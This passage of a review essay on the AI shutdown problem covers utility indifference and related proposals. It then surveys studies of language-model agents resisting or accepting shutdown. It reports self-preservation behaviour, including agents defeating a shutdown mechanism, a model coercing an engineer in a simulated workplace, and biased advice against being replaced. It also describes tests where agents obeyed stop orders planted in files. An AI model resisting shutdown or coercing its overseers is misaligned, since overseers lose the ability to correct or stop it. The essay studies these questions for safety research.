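To remove the instrumental reason as well, Mao adds a *Truncated Self-Reference Constraint*, which bars the agent from using its own continued existence as a variable in its planning. Mao says the agent could still judge a shutdown or a replacement by its effect on the goal. But if the agent would make 1,000 paperclips and its replacement 1,200, the agent has to compare the two numbers to see that it should step aside. The same comparison would give it a reason to stay on if the replacement would make only 100. The constraint must therefore either allow the comparison, which brings back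 the instrumental reason, or forbid it, which leaves the agent unable to recognise a better successor.

Mao also admits that a capable agent could protect itself under another name, such as "task continuity". The paperclip agent, for example, could plan to keep the factory's control system working. Mao considers forbidding every instrumental variable that rises and falls with the agent's own operation. But if the agent runs the factory, the supply of wire and the condition of the machines probably rise and fall with its operation too, so the ban would leave it hardly able to plan. Mao leaves the problem open.

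Mao also proposes rewarding the agent only within a single episode, so that nothing later counts, and rewarding it for supporting a successor. These measures could well weaken its reason to stay on, but they would do so by changing its goal, which the definition leaves unchanged. Mao concedes that tests of an agent's outputs can't show whether it has no preference for continuing or has only learned not to express one.

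### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Armstrong introduced *utility indifference*, a method meant to directly cancel an agent's instrumental reason to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues analyse it for an agent with a shutdown button. They want the agent to stop when somebody presses the button, to have no reason to prevent or cause a press, and to build only successors that also obey the button. Unless the button is pressed, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

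The agent has a normal utility function, which applies unless somebody presses the button, and a shutdown function, which applies if somebody does. If normal operation is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 5, the agent has a reason to prevent a press. As in Tyler's proposal, the method makes the two values equal. It does so by adding a correction to the shutdown function:

correction = expected normal value if nobody presses − expected shutdown value if somebody does.

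Here the correction is 100 − 5 = 95, which makes both outcomes worth 100. If the agent's prospects improve to 1,000, the correction rises to 995. After a press, the agent can no longer change the correction, so its best choice is to shut down, which is what the shutdown function rewards. Soares and colleagues prove that it would not give up even a little normal value to change the chance of a press.

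The correction also makes the agent careless about what it builds. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and designing the machinery to stop when someone presses the button reduces the normal value by 1. The shutdown function gives a huge penalty if the machinery keeps running after a press.

| Machinery | Normal value | Shutdown value | Correction | Corrected shutdown value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
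| Obeys the button | 99 | 5 | 94 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 100 |

The correction cancels the penalty, however large it is, so the agent builds machinery that ignores the button.

The method can also give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 when there is no press, and the correction makes shutdown worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm and shuts itself down half the time, although its designers wanted it to be indifferent to shutdown.

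An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to destructive acts after bad news so that people would press the button. It would also have a reason to stop them from pressing it after good news. Goldstein and Robinson count freedom from manipulation as the main advantage of utility indifference over their own design, but these cases show that utility indifference doesn't rule out manipulation. They also expect the exact weighting it requires to be much harder to train than a simple reward for shutdown, which seems likely.

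Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent might lose its incentive to build the arm if it instead asked what would have happened after tails if nothing had pressed the button. It would still have got 0, so building the arm would be worth only 5, the same as watching. They think the agent's carelessness about machinery is harder to fix, because the compensation itself causes it.

The shutdown function is also difficult to write. A program on a single computer can save its state and turn off the power. But an agent that is halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped its machinery at once. If it had to take the building down first, part of the agent would have to stay on for hours or days.

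## What language-model agents do when told to stop

The designs above start from an explicit utility function. Today's agents are mostly language models, programs that developers train to predict human text, then train further and connect to tools such as a command line. As Mao notes, models trained in the usual way have no explicit utility function. Researchers can't look up the value such an agent assigns to being off, so they interrupt it and see what it does.

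These tests measure how a model responds when someone orders it to stop or plans to switch it off, not whether it would stop without being told. A model may obey despite having a reason to continue, or disobey without having a survival drive. The end of a run is also a much smaller event for a language model than death is for an animal, because other copies usually keep working.

The results are harder to interpret because models learn from text written by people, most of whom want to live. A model may therefore imitate human attitudes to death without working out that it must stay on to finish a job. Mao considers this the most likely explanation for self-preserving behaviour in recent experiments, but doesn't test it. If Mao is right, the argument from evolution has a gap, because natural selection shaped the people who wrote the training text even though it didn't shape the model.

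### 63,000 requests to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, turn recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests. They cut a recording at some point, insert a request to stop, and ask a model what it does next. They used 50 tasks from each of three sets:

- SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs faults in real software.
- Terminal-Bench 2, where it works through a command line.
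- SWE-chat, which contains recorded sessions of developers working with a coding agent.

The study tested seven models on 150 recordings, inserting six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. One request simply told the agent to stop. The others gave a reason: an emergency halt by a human overseer, a failure elsewhere that required the computers, a scheduled shutdown, the cancellation of the task, or a nearly exhausted budget of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

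A language model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so an order to stop could come from its operator or from a stranger who put the words in a file. A model that ignores the order may be resisting shutdown or being sensibly cautious. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the agent check for a digital signature that only the trusted operator could have produced. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for this check before deciding.

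Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the work all counted as non-compliance. The overall rate was 0.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model on any set, 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, although its rate on SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 percent. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent on all three sets.

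On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the non-compliant replies came after a signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine. But on Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen disobeyed in 1.8 percent of cases after a confirmed check and in 28.7 percent of the rest. This gap doesn't prove that checking made the agents obey, because they chose whether to check. Agents that were going to obey anyway may have been more willing to check.

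### Without a signature, and with a false order

Biyani and colleagues also ran the six requests without any way to verify the sender. They report much higher non-compliance, up to 47.5 percent for Qwen on Terminal-Bench 2. Part of the increase comes from the counting, because in these runs every reply that didn't stop counted as non-compliant. In the main runs, a reply that neither stopped nor did any work, such as an empty one, counted as neither. The middle columns of this table apply the same rule to both, using the Terminal-Bench 2 results:

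| Model | Non-compliance in the main runs | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped on a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
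| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Six of the seven models still stopped less often when they couldn't verify the request. DeepSeek stopped more often in that case, perhaps because the signature system required replies in a strict format that DeepSeek often got wrong. An operator would want to know about all of these failures, but a badly formatted reply is poor evidence that a model has a drive to keep running.

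The last column comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers hid the overseer's emergency halt inside files and query results that the agent had to read for its task. Stopping was a mistake in this experiment because nobody with authority had asked the agent to stop. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. With only 32 cases per model, small differences mean little, but this one is very large.

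Gemini looks almost perfectly obedient in the main runs, and Qwen looks the most resistant. The planted orders suggest that this difference partly reflects how much each model trusts text that tells it to stop. Gemini also comes closest in these results to a machine that needs hardly any reason to shut itself down, though it was still following an instruction rather than coming up with the idea itself.

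A larger group of 19 models got only the plain request, without a signature, on SWE-bench Verified. Fifteen disobeyed in 10 percent of cases or fewer, including seven that never disobeyed. Sonnet 5 disobeyed in 44 percent and the small Qwen 3.5 9B in 78 percent. Each model had only 50 cases, and a different wording of the request might well have changed how the models ranked.

### The reasons the agents gave

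A separate model sorted the non-compliant replies from the main runs by the reason the agent had written down. These were the most common labels:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
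| Accepts the request but replies "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |

In nearly a fifth of the SWE-chat cases, the agent agreed to stop, mentioned no unfinished work and then chose the wrong command, which hardly counts as resistance. In others, the agent misunderstood the purpose of the request. For example, when Kimi was told that its token budget was almost gone and that it must stop, it wrote that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

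The table doesn't show whether any agent wanted to survive, because the sorting model had no label for that. Any reply expressing such a wish would have ended up under "other", which held between 5 and 12 percent of the replies. The labels also record only what an agent wrote, which may not be what caused its behaviour.

The theory does predict one of the patterns. If an agent stays on to finish its task, it should stop most readily when finishing no longer matters. The request telling the agent that its task was cancelled and that nobody would use its changes had the lowest non-compliance on all three sets, at 0.5, 1.1 and 0.3 percent. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the six requests differed in several ways. In the runs without a signature, the overseer's emergency halt had the lowest rate instead.

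The timing of non-compliance fits less well. Suppose an agent gains 10 from finishing a repair and loses 1 for each further step it takes against orders. It should then stop if it has 20 steps left but carry on if it has three. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2 percent in the last, and more agents claimed late on that they were almost done. But on Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 percent, mainly because it treated the requests as less suspicious. On SWE-chat, the overall rate barely changed.

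Agents may also behave better when they notice that they are being tested. Two other models judged how likely each transcript was to come from a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark transcripts averaged 0.95 and 0.98. SWE-chat averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. These ratings show how the tests looked to the judges, which may differ from how they looked to the agents.

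Biyani and colleagues point out two larger gaps in these tests. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send a request to stop would score as fully compliant. Every goal also came from the agent's instructions, so the results don't show how it would behave when pursuing a goal of its own learned in training.

### The Palisade and Anthropic studies

Palisade Research, a safety organisation, found much higher rates of resistance in a study by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

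In that version, the models had no instruction to accept the shutdown. With an instruction to comply, the rate of interference fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When Grok 4 was told to comply even if this disrupted its task, the rate was still 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent when the instructions gave the shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Mao cites a higher maximum of 97 percent under explicit instructions not to interfere. Palisade tested several wordings and positions for its instructions, which may explain the difference.

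Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer too much from the study: the task involved no serious harm, it was a single task, one model in thirteen accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the clearer instructions, and other researchers removed the resistance with better instructions. These are good reasons to doubt that the study predicts a catastrophe, which is Thorstad's subject, but weaker reasons to doubt that an unfinished task can motivate a model to stay on, since the three most capable models all did so before anyone asked them not to.

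In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Lynch and colleagues tested what models do before anyone orders them to shut down. They put 16 models in a simulated workplace, where the models learned from fictional emails that somebody planned to switch them off. According to Mao, Claude Opus 4 tried to coerce the engineer responsible in 96 percent of runs when the scenario left no ethical way to prevent the shutdown. That figure describes one model in a scenario designed to leave it few options, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The result shows that a model can act against a shutdown nobody has yet ordered, which Biyani and colleagues' tests couldn't detect.

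### Choosing between an old model and a new one

In both of those studies, stopping also meant leaving a task unfinished. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) removed that task and asked for advice instead. They showed a model test scores for an installed system and a possible replacement, which was better by up to five percentage points on average, and asked whether to switch. The model answered once as the installed system and once as the replacement, with the same scores each time.

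A model that judged only by the scores would give the same advice whether it was the old system or the new one. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of cases in which a model advised keeping the old system when it was the old system, and switching when it was the new one. Across 23 models and 1,000 cases, the rate ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a fast version of Grok 4. Thirteen models were above 40 percent.

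A model that answered at random would score 25 percent on this measure, because its answers would be "keep" and then "switch" in a quarter of cases. The reverse pattern, "switch" and then "keep", would be equally common, but Migliarini and colleagues found that it was extremely rare, so chance can't explain the high rates.

The researchers also asked the models to judge the same cases as an outsider. The outsider's advice mostly agreed with the replacement's. In the models with the highest rates, it agreed weakly or not at all with the installed system's advice, so most of the bias came from the role of the installed system, which stood to be replaced. The bias was strongest when the two systems were nearly equal, where a model could more easily find an excuse. In six models tested further, the bias persisted even when the installed system was a known security risk.

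The models' objections to being replaced depended a good deal on how their role was worded. One version of Qwen3-30B had an objection rate of 76.6 percent. This fell to 67.9 percent when the instructions described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system, and to 32.1 percent when they told the model to accept being replaced. For a version that reasons at length before answering, the same changes lowered the rate from 33.2 percent to 16.7 and 3.2 percent, respectively. Both versions objected less when the successor could count as a continuation of themselves. An agent with a goal such as "the parcels that I deliver" might do the same.

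But the model was playing a part, so it may have said what it expected a threatened machine to say without wanting to survive. A low rate is also ambiguous. In a further test with real model names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to give way to almost any rival, including some with worse scores, which was consistent but not good advice.

### A drive, a task or unclear instructions

Palisade's results could come from a survival drive, from the models' reason to finish their task, or from confusion about which instruction came first. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports an attempt to separate these. The company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, rebuilt the mathematics test and ran it 1,000 times in each version on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

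| What the model was told | How often it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down after it has finished the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each. The measure was strict and counted anything other than compliance as a failure. Sometimes the model did nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept the shutdown, so the clearer instructions also specified what to do. In a third of the failures in the first version, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

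The team concluded that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. It didn't claim that its new instructions would work everywhere, and 1,000 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. The team also tested Palisade's clarified instructions, which worked less well than its own.

The comparison of on with off shows how far this evidence goes. Add a term *w* for the value that the model places on doing as it is told. It then complies when

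G(off) + *w* > G(on) + *s*.

Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to a model and obeying an unclear order to stop is worth 5. The model resists, with or without a survival drive. If clearer instructions raise the value of obeying to 20, it complies, even with a survival drive worth 1. Once the task is finished, it complies with the unclear order if any survival drive is worth less than 5. The experiments are therefore evidence against a drive strong enough to outweigh an instruction, but they can't be used to distinguish a weak drive from none. The team accepts that the model may have a mild preference for staying on.

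Thorstad makes a similar point with his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. An agent's preferences when left alone differ from its preferences once somebody has asked it to stop.

In the comments on the DeepMind post, one commenter distinguished *narrow* from *general* instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown only while it sees that shutdown would prevent its current task. In the general kind, training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override this. The commenter thought the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following explained all the results.

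Another commenter replied that the narrow kind was the original worry. This commenter argued that a model can be a problem without a lasting drive if it works out in every new task that staying on is useful, and that people can't write an exception for every unwelcome thing that might help with a task. The first commenter was less worried, because people who set the task can also set its limits. The two agreed about most of what the models had done, but not about whether future models will take their goals from instructions or carry goals of their own from one task to the next.

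The narrow explanation seems the best supported of the three. The unclear-instructions explanation conflicts with it less than it first appears to, because a model with no drive to finish its task would have had no conflict to resolve. Unclear instructions also don't easily explain why Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs after the instructions had addressed that conflict. Migliarini and colleagues' results are the hardest to reconcile with the narrow explanation, since their models had no task that shutdown would interrupt, but those models may only have been playing their assigned role.

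### Stopping without an order

To test for self-shutdown, researchers would have to remove the order to stop, setting *w* to zero, and let the agent's own choices determine how long it runs. Simple game agents have ended their own episodes under these conditions, as the Chinese wolf did. Two designs come closer to testing for self-shutdown in language models and in agents trained to accept shutdown.

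*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a simulated world without telling them to survive. Each agent uses 1 unit of energy per step to stand still, 2 to move and 150 to reproduce. When its energy reaches zero, it dies and leaves the simulation. An agent with 50 units that stands still and gains no more energy lasts 50 steps.

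Unlike an ordinary program, an agent in this world has to act to keep running. The design can therefore distinguish an agent that tries to keep running from one that merely does, but it can't easily show why an agent tries. A model trained on text about thousands of games and animals may gather food because characters in such a world do that. Its "death" also removes only a character, while the model keeps running.

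Cullen and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained agents not to care how long they run. Thorstad describes their small grid worlds, in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the run longer. The reward encourages the agent to choose between long and short runs at random and to collect as many coins as it can in whichever it gets. The researchers measured the randomness with

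−Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each length. With two lengths, this is 1 for an even split and about 0.47 if the agent picks one of them 90 percent of the time. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both randomness and coins.

These agents often let a run end early without being told to, even though more coins are available. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 101, an ordinary agent learns to take the long run, while one that chooses each equally often collects 51 on average. Training also made the agents indifferent to run length, so the result doesn't show what an agent would do if its designers had just left out a survival drive.

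Mao looked at how models write about their own ending when nothing threatens them. After further training on 500 synthetic texts, a model's writing shifted towards acceptance on all five of Mao's measures. This shows only that the tone of a model's writing is easy to change.

A more direct test would give a model a command that ends its run, no order to use it and no work left to do. Continuing to run would have to reduce something the model cares about, such as a charity's funds, by a small, known amount. In theory, a model with no survival drive would use the command to avoid even the smallest loss, while one with a drive would use it only once the loss exceeded *s*. The researchers would still have to make sure the model understood the command and didn't mistake the test for a puzzle, as Gemini often did.
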